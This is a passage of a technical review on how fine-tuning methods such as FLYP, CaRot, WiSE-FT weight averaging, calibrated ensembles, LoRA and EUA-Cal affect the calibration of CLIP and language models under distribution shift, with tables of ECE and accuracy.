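Oh and colleagues measure the calibration of CLIP models under shift, using fine-tuning methods that start from different heads. Full fine-tuning starts from a text head and LP-FT from a probed one. A third method, FLYP (short for "finetune like you pretrain"), has no separate head. It continues CLIP's original training by matching images to captions made from the class names, and updates both the image and text networks. The fine-tuned text network then supplies the head, as in the zero-shot model.

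The table gives average ECE in percent over the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Model | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning (text head) | LP-FT (random head, then probed) | FLYP (no separate head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7.4 | 21.9 | 14.7 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.6 | 28.0 | 32.7 | 21.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 7.1 | 20.4 or 25.2 | 25.2 or 20.4 | 14.7 |

(The paper's tables contradict each other on ViT-L/14.)

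FLYP was better calibrated than full fine-tuning on all three models. On ResNet-50, its ECE was 6.7 points lower, but its accuracy under shift was only slightly higher (42.7% against 42.0%), so most of the drop in ECE did not come from higher accuracy. On ViT-L/14, it was also at least five points more accurate, so higher accuracy could explain part of its lower ECE. FLYP was better calibrated than LP-FT on ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 but worse on ViT-B/16.

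FLYP roughly doubled the zero-shot model's ECE, although its head can't grow the way a probed head does. CLIP scales every image and text vector to length 1 before comparing them, so no class's column can become longer than the others. But the loss is still a cross-entropy over the captions in each batch, so it falls as the model becomes more confident. The model can become more confident by turning an image's vector further towards the right caption and away from the wrong ones.

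FLYP's advantage is hard to credit to the missing head alone, because FLYP also trains the text network and uses a different loss and a learning rate one third of that for full fine-tuning. The starting heads in the other two methods also differ in more than size, since the text head already classifies well before any training. None of these comparisons changes the head while holding everything else fixed.

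### Changing the training target

If cross-entropy enlarges logits because its target is 100% confidence, a lower target should limit them. Label smoothing, which improved RoBERTa's calibration on HellaSWAG, sets a lower target. With a target of 90% for the correct class, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by $\ln(9(K-1))$, where $K$ is the number of classes. That is 3.3 for four classes and 9.1 for a thousand. A larger gap increases the loss.

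Oh and colleagues added label smoothing to a version of FLYP with their singular-value penalty. Average ECE under shift fell from 18.0% to 12.6%. Accuracy hardly changed (59.5% and 59.6%), so nearly all of this gain is in calibration. They then replaced label smoothing with self-distillation, which also trains the model to match the probabilities from a slowly updated average of its own earlier weights, starting from the pretrained CLIP. ECE under shift fell to 7.9%, about the zero-shot level, and accuracy rose to 62.6%. Label smoothing softens the target equally for every image, while the averaged model can give less confident predictions for difficult images than for easy ones. Starting the average from the pretrained model also keeps the fine-tuned model close to it, so the experiment doesn't show whether this closeness or the image-specific targets matter more.

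The choice of training loss also affects calibration when only the head is trained. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features*, a 2026 benchmark, compares losses designed for calibration on frozen features in 15 combinations of dataset and model. No loss was best in every case, and the results depended on the kind of pretrained features. With CLIP, any gains came from directly penalizing the gap between confidence and accuracy. With DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, the losses gave little reliable improvement beyond temperature scaling. Convolutional networks pretrained on data similar to the task did best with losses that weight examples by the model's confidence or by how clearly the correct class outscores the others.

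The DINOv2 result suggests that most of the error a new head could fix there was in the overall logit scale, which a single temperature also corrects. For the other kinds of features, the choice of loss evidently changes confidence in ways that a single temperature can't reproduce. *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks* reports a related result for an image network without general pretraining. Retraining only the classification layers from scratch on frozen features left accuracy at about 91.6% but made the model less certain about images near the boundaries between classes, as a well-calibrated model should be.

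Logit scale can also differ between classes. *Finetuning is fine if calibrated* examines models fine-tuned on only some of the classes that the pretrained model could recognise. These models lose accuracy on the missing classes, even though their features for those classes are often better than before. The logits of the two groups of classes end up on different scales, and a simple correction after training restores much of the lost accuracy. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because it never changes which class the model predicts.

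## Does averaging fine-tuned and pretrained weights restore calibration?

Changing the starting head or the loss affects confidence during training, whereas weight interpolation moves an already fine-tuned model's weights part of the way back towards the pretrained ones. Zero-shot CLIP is much better calibrated under distribution shift than fully fine-tuned CLIP, so interpolating between the two might recover some of the lost calibration.

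### Choosing the mixing coefficient

In WiSE-FT, $\alpha$ is the share of the fine-tuned weights in the average, so 0 gives the zero-shot model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Trying another value requires no further training, so Wortsman and colleagues tested values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.05. The table shows the accuracy of ViT-B/16 in percent for some of these values.

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
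|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.70 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaged model is more accurate than both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on ImageNet and on the shifted sets. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value as the default, and it came within half a point of the best average accuracy under shift in all four cases they compared. Choosing $\alpha$ to maximize ImageNet accuracy would give a value between 0.65 and 0.75, where accuracy under shift is two to four points below its peak.

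The main paper reports accuracy but not calibration error. Its closest measure to confidence is the margin, the gap between a model's highest and second-highest logits.

### Why the average still classifies well

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, the smallest two-layer network multiplies its input by $b$ and then by $v$. It returns the input unchanged when $v = b = 1$ and when $v = b = -1$, but averaging these weights gives $v = b = 0$, which returns zero for every input. Large networks have many more sets of weights that compute the same function. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starts usually gives a network that does no better than guessing.

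Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its result is more likely to be compatible with them. Wortsman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, a property called linear mode connectivity. They observed something similar between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, accuracy at each $\alpha$ was at least the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They do not explain why, and they describe the link between errors on familiar and shifted data as an open question. The observation also covers only accuracy, and confidence can be wrong all along the line while accuracy stays high.

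### When only the head differs

The effect on confidence is easy to work out if fine-tuning changes only the classifier head. Both models then compute the same features $\phi(x)$, and the logits are linear in the head's weights $W$:

$$\big[(1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big]^\top \phi(x) = (1-\alpha)\,z_0 + \alpha\,z_1$$

Averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits $z_0$ and $z_1$. Suppose a single logit favours class A when positive and class B when negative. The zero-shot model's logit is +1, which gives A a probability of 73%. The fine-tuned model's logit is –4, which gives B a probability of 98%. The average logit is –1.5, so the mixed model still predicts B, but with 82% confidence. Averaging the two models' probabilities instead would lower the confidence in B to 63%.

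Because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, in this setting the mixed model's NLL on every input, familiar or not, is at most the weighted average of the two models' NLLs. If A is the right answer in the example, the two models have NLLs of 0.31 and 4.02, which average 2.17, and the midpoint has an NLL of 1.70. This guarantee does not extend to ECE.

The example depends on the fine-tuned model having the larger logit. If the zero-shot model's logit were +4 and the fine-tuned model's were –1, the midpoint would answer A with 82% confidence, more than the fine-tuned model's 73% on B. Cases like this may be common on unfamiliar data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head of CLIP, the fine-tuned model had the larger average margin on ImageNet, but the zero-shot model had the larger one under distribution shift. This helps accuracy, because when the two models disagree,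 the mixture tends to give the zero-shot model's answer on the data where that model is more often right. It also means that the mixture does not always lower confidence on unfamiliar data.

### When the encoder changes too

Once the layers below the head have moved as well, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging logits. The two-weight network shows the difference. At $\alpha = 0.5$,

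$$\frac{v_0+v_1}{2}\cdot\frac{b_0+b_1}{2} = \frac{v_0b_0 + v_1b_1}{2} - \frac{(v_1-v_0)(b_1-b_0)}{4}$$

The last term disappears if only one of the two weights has changed. In the constructed example of fine-tuning with cross-entropy, both weights grew from 1 to 3, and the logit on the training input grew from 1 to 9. Averaging the logits gives 5, and averaging the weights gives 4. On the unfamiliar input, where only $v$ mattered, both averages give a logit of 2, or 88% confidence. The pretrained model's confidence was 73% and the fine-tuned model's was 95%.

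A deep network has many nonlinear layers, so the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs has no simple form and could go in either direction. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two methods on fully fine-tuned CLIP models. Both improved the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift, and averaging outputs took twice the computation because it runs both networks. The comparison supports treating weight averaging like output averaging for accuracy, but calibration has to be measured directly.

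### Measured calibration after averaging

Oh and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to their ViT-B/16 models. The table shows the results, in percent, before and after averaging with the zero-shot model. The zero-shot model had an ECE of 5.7% on ImageNet and 7.4% under shift.

| Method | ECE under shift, before | ECE under shift, after | ECE on ImageNet, before | ECE on ImageNet, after | Accuracy under shift, before | Accuracy under shift, after |
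|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.9 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| LP-FT | 14.7 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| FLYP | 18.4 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 59.4 | 63.4 |

Averaging recovered about two thirds of the calibration that full fine-tuning had lost under distribution shift, a little over a quarter of what FLYP had lost and a tenth of what LP-FT had lost. No averaged model was as well calibrated as the zero-shot one. Full fine-tuning had the highest ECE of the three methods before averaging and the lowest after it. Averaging reduced its ECE most on the hardest sets, from 30.0% to 15.1% on ImageNet-A and from 25.4% to 13.9% on ImageNet Sketch. For LP-FT and FLYP, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so averaging may not have lowered their confidence.

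It is hard to tell how much of these differences the methods cause, because the coefficient also differs between them. Oh and colleagues say they picked the coefficient with the lowest ECE on ImageNet for each method. But averaging raised FLYP's ECE on ImageNet from 6.4% to 7.7%, while a coefficient of 1 would have left it at 6.4% and a coefficient of 0 would have given the zero-shot model's 5.7%. Perhaps they excluded 0 and 1, or picked the coefficient using different images from those in their reported results. The tables do not list the coefficients. LP-FT's small changes would fit a coefficient close to 1. If that was the coefficient, a value nearer the middle might have improved its calibration much more.

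The rule is also questionable because ImageNet contains no information about how overconfident a model will be on sketches, just as it was a poor guide to the best $\alpha$ for accuracy. Results at a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 would have been easier to interpret.

Temperature scaling, like averaging, needs only ImageNet data. After temperature scaling, full fine-tuning had an ECE under shift of 12.6%, about the same as after averaging, while LP-FT had 9.8%, well below the 14.0% after averaging. Unlike temperature scaling, averaging also makes the model more accurate. One could average first and then fit a temperature, but Oh and colleagues report the two corrections only separately.

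### Moving averages during training

Averaging can also happen while fine-tuning is under way. A moving average keeps a second copy of the weights, $\mu$, and after each step shifts it slightly towards the current weights $\theta_t$:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

If an exponential moving average of the weights with decay $\beta$ starts from the pretrained weights, they still make up a share $\beta^T$ of it after $T$ steps. An average of the weights seen in training makes up the rest. Wortsman and colleagues point out that this is WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1 - \beta^T$, using that training average as the fine-tuned weights. In their experiments, changing $\beta$ moved accuracy along the same curve as changing $\alpha$.

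The self-distillation that Oh and colleagues compared with label smoothing also relies on a moving average, which serves as the teacher. Their full method, CaRot, adds two terms to the contrastive loss of FLYP:

$$L = L_{\text{FLYP}} + 0.2\,\|W_vW_v^\top - I\|_F^2 + 1.5\,L_{\text{SD}}$$

The first addition is the singular-value penalty, which pushes the last layer of the image network, $W_v$, towards orthogonality. The second, $L_{\text{SD}}$, measures how much the model's probabilities for matching images and captions in a batch differ from the teacher's.

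The teacher starts as the pretrained CLIP but soon moves away from it. It updates every 500 steps, with $\beta$ rising to 0.9, and training takes about 25,000 steps. The pretrained weights make up at most 59% of the teacher after the first of the ten passes over ImageNet, and at most $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, after all 50 updates. The pretrained model therefore influences the targets directly mostly at the start. Later, the teacher is mainly an average of the fine-tuned model's recent weights, and the early targets have helped keep that model from becoming overconfident.

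Oh and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 with and without each part. They also tested the same additions with ordinary cross-entropy in place of the contrastive loss. The table gives ECE under shift, in percent, and accuracy under shift for the contrastive version.

| Added to the loss | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, contrastive | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.9 | 18.4 | 59.4 |
| Orthogonality term | 20.5 | 18.0 | 59.5 |
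| Teacher | 17.0 | 7.7 | 62.3 |
| Both | 17.6 | 7.9 | 62.6 |

Nearly all of CaRot's improvement comes from the teacher. With the contrastive loss, the teacher alone lowered ECE by 10.6 points. The orthogonality term alone lowered it by 0.3, and adding it to the teacher made ECE under shift slightly worse, though it improved ECE on ImageNet from 5.2% to 4.7%. The bound that motivated the orthogonality term therefore explains little of the result. The teacher was less than half as effective with cross-entropy, possibly because the contrastive version also updates the text network, so the teacher can restrain both networks.

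Raising the teacher's weight in the loss from 0 to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 lowered ECE under shift from 18.0% to 13.8%, 10.0%, 7.9% and 7.8%. ECE on ImageNet was lowest at a weight of 1, so choosing the weight on that basis would have given 10.0% under shift, about two points higher than at 1.5 or 2. Oh and colleagues chose 1.5 because of its effect on the smallest singular value.

CaRot's results on the other two CLIP models are mixed. On ViT-L/14, its ECE under shift was 7.4%, almost as low as the zero-shot model's 7.1%. On ResNet-50, the summary table lists 17.1% for CaRot, compared with 9.6% for the zero-shot model and 21.3% for FLYP. However, CaRot's five figures in the detailed table average 21.1%, which would be almost no improvement over FLYP. That table lists the same figure for ImageNet-A and sketches, probably because of a copying error, since an ECE of 14.6% on sketches would produce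 the 17.1% average.

Averaging the weights of the finished CaRot model with those of the zero-shot model raised accuracy under shift to 63.8%, while ECE stayed at 7.9%. Training had apparently already produced most of the calibration benefit possible from weight interpolation.

A model can also reach a low ECE without averaging. Lipsum-FT, which Oh and colleagues include as a baseline, fine-tunes with cross-entropy and a penalty on changes in a measure of agreement between images and text. The resulting model had an ECE of 3.8% on ImageNet and 9.1% under distribution shift, where its accuracy was 61.0%. It was slightly better calibrated than the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2.

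Temperature scaling worsened both methods' calibration under shift, raising CaRot's ECE from 7.9% to 9.3% and Lipsum-FT's from 9.1% to 10.0%. This is probably because both were slightly underconfident on ImageNet, so the fitted temperature raised their confidence on all data, including data where it was already too high.

### Averages of several fine-tuned models

A "model soup" averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same start, and it need not include the pretrained model. Oh and colleagues include Model Stock, a 2024 method that works with a few fine-tuned models, in a comparison that uses accuracy figures from the Model Stock paper. Model Stock had the highest accuracy on ImageNet (84.1%) and ImageNet-V2 (74.8%). On ImageNet-R it reached 71.8%, close to full fine-tuning's 70.1% but below the 77.2% of the WiSE-FT average of the fully fine-tuned model. The comparison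 gives no ECE for Model Stock because the original paper doesn't include one.

Averaging models fine-tuned on the same data may improve calibration less than averaging fine-tuned and pretrained models. Averaging logits lowers confidence mainly where the models disagree, and models fine-tuned on the same data tend to agree, including in their mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues found that two linear heads trained on the same data ended up nearly identical, while the predictions of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models differed more. The sparse heads in the earlier soups evidently differed enough for averaging to lower confidence.

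### Calibrating before averaging

Averaging works badly if one model's logits are much too large, because that model then decides almost every disagreement. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, correct the logit scales first. They pair a standard model, which is better on familiar data, with a robust one, which is better on unfamiliar data. For some image tasks the pair is full fine-tuning and linear probing, and for ImageNet it is a fine-tuned CLIP and the zero-shot one. They divide each model's logits by its own temperature, which they choose so that its average confidence on familiar validation data equals its accuracy there. Then they average the probabilities:

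$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{std}}}{T_{\text{std}}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_{\text{rob}}}{T_{\text{rob}}}\right)$$

In the example with logits of +1 and –4, suppose the fine-tuned model's logits are five times too large. Dividing by a temperature of 5 turns –4 into –0.8, which changes the combined answer from B to A.

Over 11 natural shifts, the calibrated average reached 74.5% accuracy on unfamiliar data, compared with 72.3% for the robust model and 65.2% for the standard one. It was also the most accurate on familiar data. Over a wider set of 14 shifts, it reached 74.7%, compared with 73.1% for a plain average without temperatures and 72.1% for an average whose mixing weight was chosen by accuracy on familiar data. On ImageNet-R, choosing the weight this way reduced accuracy from 77.5% to 64.0% when averaging probabilities, because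 it favoured the fine-tuned model. Choosing WiSE-FT's $\alpha$ by ImageNet accuracy has the same problem.

The average of two calibrated models can be accurate without being calibrated. Kumar and colleagues prove that if two models are each calibrated, the classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent once the true class is known, the best way to combine the models is to add their logits rather than average them. If two such models each give an answer 73%, their combined confidence should be 88%. Averaging keeps it at 73%, which is too low. If the second model copied the first, 73% would be right. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version fall between independence and copying, so averaging calibrated versions of them could leave the result underconfident on familiar data.

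Kumar and colleagues report ECE for the two models in each pair but not for their average. After the temperature correction, the standard models had an ECE of 1.6% on familiar data and 11.3% on unfamiliar data, while the robust models had 2.3% and 6.8%.

Their fine-tuned ImageNet model has exactly the same accuracies as the model trained from a random head in the feature-distortion paper, so it is very probably the same one. Before any correction, its ECE was 6.1% on ImageNet-V2 and 13.3% on ImageNet Sketch. Oh and colleagues measured 14.7% and 25.4% for the model that started from the text head, although that model was more accurate on sketches. The training settings differed in other ways too, but a better starting head evidently doesn't ensure better calibration. How much calibration averaging has to restore also varies widely between fine-tuned models.

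## Are low-rank adapters better calibrated than full fine-tuning?

Weight interpolation moves a fine-tuned model back towards its pretrained weights. LoRA limits how far the model moves during fine-tuning, because it keeps the pretrained weights frozen. If calibration suffers when a model moves too far from its pretrained state, LoRA should harm calibration less than full fine-tuning does.

### What a low-rank update can change

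In practice, the correction $BA$ comes with a scaling factor $s$:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. Common software lets the user choose $\alpha$ and sets $s = \alpha/r$. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* uses a rank of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 16, which gives $s = 2$ under this convention.

A low-rank adapter changes the features passed to later layers even though $W_0$ is frozen, because the layer's output for an input $x$ becomes $W_0x + sB(Ax)$. The low rank restricts the directions in which the output can change but not the size of the change. Suppose the adapted matrix feeds straight into a classifier head with $K$ classes and no bias. The logits depend only on the part of the features that lies in the span of the head's $K$ columns, so an update of rank $K$ is enough to multiply every logit by any number. With four answer options, a rank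 of 8 is more than enough. Real transformers have other layers in between, including normalisation, but a low rank doesn't by itself limit confidence.

Tomihari and Sato confirmed on RTE that both methods change the features. In the pretrained RoBERTa, the feature vectors of different examples point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Full fine-tuning lowered this to 0.26 and LoRA to 0.76. LoRA also raised Fisher's discriminant ratio, which measures how well the features separate the two classes, from 86 to about 3,000, though full fine-tuning raised it several times more.

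Lowering the scaling factor after training is a form of weight interpolation. For $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$W_0 + s\,BA = (1-s)\,W_0 + s\,(W_0 + BA)$$

For a language model that needs no new head, this is exactly WiSE-FT with $\alpha = s$. Changing the factor before training has a different effect because it changes how fast the weights move.

The first training step shows why, in the theory of Tomihari and Sato, LoRA trains like full fine-tuning up to a constant factor. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. Full fine-tuning by gradient descent changes the matrix by $-\eta G$. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so $A$ has no gradient yet and only $B$ moves, by $-\eta s\,GA^\top$. The matrix therefore changes by

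$$\Delta W = -\eta s^2\, G A^\top A$$

The entries of $A$ are random, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, so $A^\top A$ is on average $r\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix. LoRA's first step is therefore, on average, the full fine-tuning step multiplied by $s^2 r \sigma^2$. If that factor is small, a higher learning rate can make up for it, and in practice LoRA uses higher rates. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the LoRA learning rate that gave the best accuracy was 10 or 20 times the rate for full fine-tuning.

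On this view, suitable settings could cancel any calibration advantage LoRA has. But the argument covers only the start of training, and it holds only on average over random draws of $A$. With a rank of 8, any single draw keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along eight random directions.

### Eight alternatives to full fine-tuning on RoBERTa

He and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and seven other methods intended to preserve pretrained features. Two of them, like LoRA, freeze the pretrained weights. Bottleneck adapters insert small trainable modules after each sub-layer, and prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the keys and values in each attention layer. Four others, described earlier, are the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, Mixout, and joint training to predict hidden words, with (JL-P) or without (JL-D) Wikipedia text. The last row adds label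 smoothing to JL-P.

Each cell gives ECE in percent, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over five runs. The second dataset in each pair is the unfamiliar one.

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | Quora | Twitter | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.2 (91.9) | 4.1 (79.9) | 2.4 (91.3) | 10.1 (86.2) | 1.4 (84.0) | 8.8 (43.0) |
| Bottleneck adapters | 1.3 (91.3) | 2.0 (79.2) | 1.4 (90.2) | 9.8 (85.6) | 3.3 (82.4) | 11.1 (43.9) |
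| LoRA | 1.3 (89.9) | 1.7 (77.5) | 1.1 (88.5) | 8.6 (85.5) | 5.1 (80.0) | 4.4 (43.2) |
| Prefix tuning | 1.7 (89.1) | 1.5 (76.1) | 1.5 (87.7) | 8.0 (85.3) | 4.2 (80.7) | 5.8 (42.9) |
| Penalty on weight distance | 1.7 (91.1) | 0.9 (78.4) | 1.3 (90.0) | 8.0 (85.3) | 1.3 (84.2) | 8.2 (42.7) |
| Mixout | 1.7 (90.7) | 1.1 (78.8) | 1.2 (89.8) | 5.8 (83.7) | 0.8 (83.2) | 7.5 (45.2) |
| JL-D | 0.7 (92.0) | 1.3 (79.9) | 0.6 (90.4) | 6.5 (86.7) | 0.9 (84.5) | 7.6 (43.8) |
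| JL-P | 1.1 (91.7) | 1.2 (79.4) | 0.9 (90.5) | 1.3 (86.5) | 1.9 (83.5) | 5.2 (44.8) |
| JL-P with label smoothing | 1.5 (91.8) | 1.9 (80.0) | 0.8 (90.4) | 2.2 (86.4) | 1.2 (83.6) | 1.6 (44.1) |

He and colleagues conclude that methods that preserve pretrained features are generally better calibrated than full fine-tuning, especially on unfamiliar data. Excluding the row with label smoothing, ECE is lower than with full fine-tuning in 37 of the table's 42 comparisons. Four of the five exceptions are on SWAG, where bottleneck adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning and JL-P all did worse, and the fifth is bottleneck adapters on HellaSWAG. In the appendix, JL-D trained to match the pretrained model's word probabilities also did worse on HellaSWAG, with an ECE of 10.1%.

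The claim is weakest for bottleneck adapters. Their average ECE on the three unfamiliar sets is 7.7%, the same as for full fine-tuning, so freezing the pretrained weights evidently isn't enough to improve calibration on average. They halved ECE on MNLI, left it about the same on Twitter, and raised it on HellaSWAG.

LoRA lowered average ECE on the unfamiliar sets from 7.7% with full fine-tuning to 4.9%. On the familiar sets, it raised the average from 2.0% to 2.5%, entirely because of SWAG. The gain on unfamiliar data was uneven. On Twitter, LoRA removed 1.5 of 10.1 points, a smaller share of the error than on Quora. Based on the confidence histograms, He and colleagues described LoRA and similar methods as having a slight effect on unfamiliar text, unlike Mixout and JL-P.

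LoRA was also two to four points less accurate than full fine-tuning on every familiar dataset. On MNLI, its accuracy and ECE were both 2.4 points lower. Higher accuracy therefore can't explain LoRA's lower ECE, but a weaker fit to the training data might. LoRA's ECE was higher on SWAG (5.1%) than on HellaSWAG, even though its accuracy was 37 points higher on SWAG. LoRA was probably underconfident on SWAG, and the same low confidence suited HellaSWAG better. Label smoothing had this effect on the same two datasets in Desai and Durrett's experiments. The published results don't show whether LoRA was overconfident or underconfident, so this is a guess.

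JL-P has the best results on unfamiliar data, but He and colleagues chose the settings for joint training using validation data from both the familiar and unfamiliar sources. They chose the learning rate for LoRA, bottleneck adapters and prefix tuning by accuracy on the familiar source alone. Part of JL-P's lead over LoRA comes from this extra information.

The penalty on weight distance and Mixout both needed strong settings to help. Mixout worked best when it reset 90% of the weights to their pretrained values at each step, and it lowered accuracy on Twitter by 2.5 points. The chosen strength for the distance penalty was 10 for SNLI, 20 for Quora and only 1 for SWAG, which may be why the penalty hardly changed ECE on SWAG or HellaSWAG. In joint training, raising the weight of the hidden-word loss brought the features closer to their pretrained values and lowered ECE, until classification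 got worse. This gradual response is better evidence that staying close to the pretrained model helps than the comparison between methods, which differ in many ways at once.

A model can also reach a low ECE without staying close to its pretrained state. He and colleagues list published results for Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples and their labels and does nothing specific to preserve pretrained features. Its ECE was 1.4% on MNLI, 4.0% on Twitter and 1.9% on HellaSWAG, lower than LoRA's on all three. The training settings differed slightly, but probably not enough to explain a gap as large as the one on Twitter.

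### LoRA and full fine-tuning on GLUE

LoRA's advantage is less consistent in a newer comparison on familiar data. In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices in each attention layer. The table gives ECE in percent, with the spread between runs, for five of the tasks.

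| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 12.0 ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 10.4 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |

LoRA had the lower ECE on three of these tasks, and Trojan and Gebala report that it was also better calibrated on the sixth, MNLI. Only the QNLI difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. They conclude that whether LoRA improves calibration depends on the task.

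Trojan and Gebala's RTE result contradicts Tomihari and Sato's. LoRA's ECE is about 12% in both studies, but full fine-tuning's is 21.2% in Tomihari and Sato's and 10.4% in Trojan and Gebala's newer one. Trojan and Gebala started full fine-tuning on RTE from a model already trained on MNLI, a much larger dataset for nearly the same task, and they used a larger RoBERTa. Either difference could have made full fine-tuning less overconfident. The comparison may therefore depend as much on how well researchers set up full fine-tuning as on LoRA itself.

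Trojan and Gebala also restricted the adapter further. They used a small second network, a hyper-network, to generate the matrix $B$ for every layer and kept $A$ at its random starting values. With a transformer as the hyper-network, ECE fell from 12.0% to 10.0% on CoLA and from 4.6% to 2.8% on SST-2, while performance on both tasks dropped slightly. With a simpler hyper-network, keeping $A$ fixed did not lower ECE compared with ordinary LoRA on either task and greatly reduced performance on CoLA, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the lower ECE. In all versions, training longer worsened calibration, even while the task scores kept improving.

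### Single adapters and ensembles on images

LoRA does not ensure good calibration on images either. Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (*ST-LoRA*, 2026) trained models to label every pixel in photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper plants. On the cauliflower images, both a single LoRA adapter and a single baseline model were severely overconfident, even on data from the same source as the training set.

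Averaging the predictions of several adapters improved calibration much more. Farag and colleagues saved adapters at several points in one training run, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles to make them differ. An ensemble of full sets of weights saved the same way was slightly better calibrated at most confidence levels, but underconfident in its most confident predictions. Their claim that ST-LoRA has competitive calibration under distribution shift is about the adapter ensemble, so it isn't evidence that a single adapter keeps its calibration on corrupted images.

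Rank matters in such an ensemble because it limits how much the members can differ. Farag and colleagues also found that adapting the feed-forward layers mattered most for this task, whereas language-model studies usually adapt only the attention layers. A calibration result for LoRA with one choice of layers, rank and scaling factor may therefore not apply to another.

### LoRA on Llama and Qwen models

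The experiments on Llama and Qwen models in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* compare LoRA only with other ways of training an adapter, not with full fine-tuning. They do show how overconfident ordinary LoRA can become. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of multiple-choice science questions and tested it on new questions from the same set.

| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if certain of every answer |
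|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 92.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| SciQ | 11,679 | 93.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

On all three datasets, the LoRA model's ECE was within about a tenth of the limit in the last column, which is its error rate. ECE was highest on the smallest dataset, but SciQ has five times as many training questions as ARC-Easy and gave almost the same ECE. The model was nearly certain of all its answers, so its ECE mostly reflects how many it got wrong. A fully fine-tuned model with the same accuracy could hardly have had a higher ECE. Qwen3-8B's ECE on ARC-Challenge was also close to its error rate, at 8.1% compared with 8.5%.

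LoRA models are better calibrated early in training. Early in training on SciQ with LoRA, Llama 3 8B had an accuracy of 93.0% and an ECE of 2.8%. Further training raised its accuracy to 93.4% and its ECE to 6.3%.

### Anchoring confidence to its early values

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* proposes EUA-Cal, which keeps a frozen copy of this early model as an anchor and adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy loss. The first penalises predictions that move away from the early model's probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$. The second compares the predictions with probabilities based on how close each example's early features are to the typical features of each class.

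The first penalty is the easier one to work out. Cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the penalty is lowest, for a single training example with correct answer $y$, when the model's probabilities are

$$p = \frac{\text{onehot}(y) + \lambda\,p^{\text{early}}}{1+\lambda}$$

where onehot($y$) assigns 100% to the correct answer. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an example on which the early model gave the correct answer 60% gets a target of 93%, and one on which it gave 98% gets a target of 99.7%. This is label smoothing with a different target for each example, much like the self-distillation that improved CLIP's calibration.

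To test the method under distribution shift, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B only on ARC-Easy. The table gives ECE in percent, with accuracy in brackets, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | LoRA | LoRA with label smoothing | LoRA with EUA-Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (familiar) | 6.5 (92.8) | 3.8 (91.9) | 1.7 (92.7) |
| SciQ | 6.7 (92.4) | 5.0 (90.9) | 2.5 (92.2) |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3 (79.8) | 18.7 (76.2) | 9.3 (77.6) |
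| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 (72.1) | 21.8 (72.2) | 12.5 (73.1) |

Anchoring roughly halved ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA but lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge by two points. Label smoothing reduced ECE on the familiar set but not on ARC-Challenge, so targets that differ between examples seem to matter. Even with anchoring, ECE on CommonsenseQA was 12.5%, which is far from good calibration.

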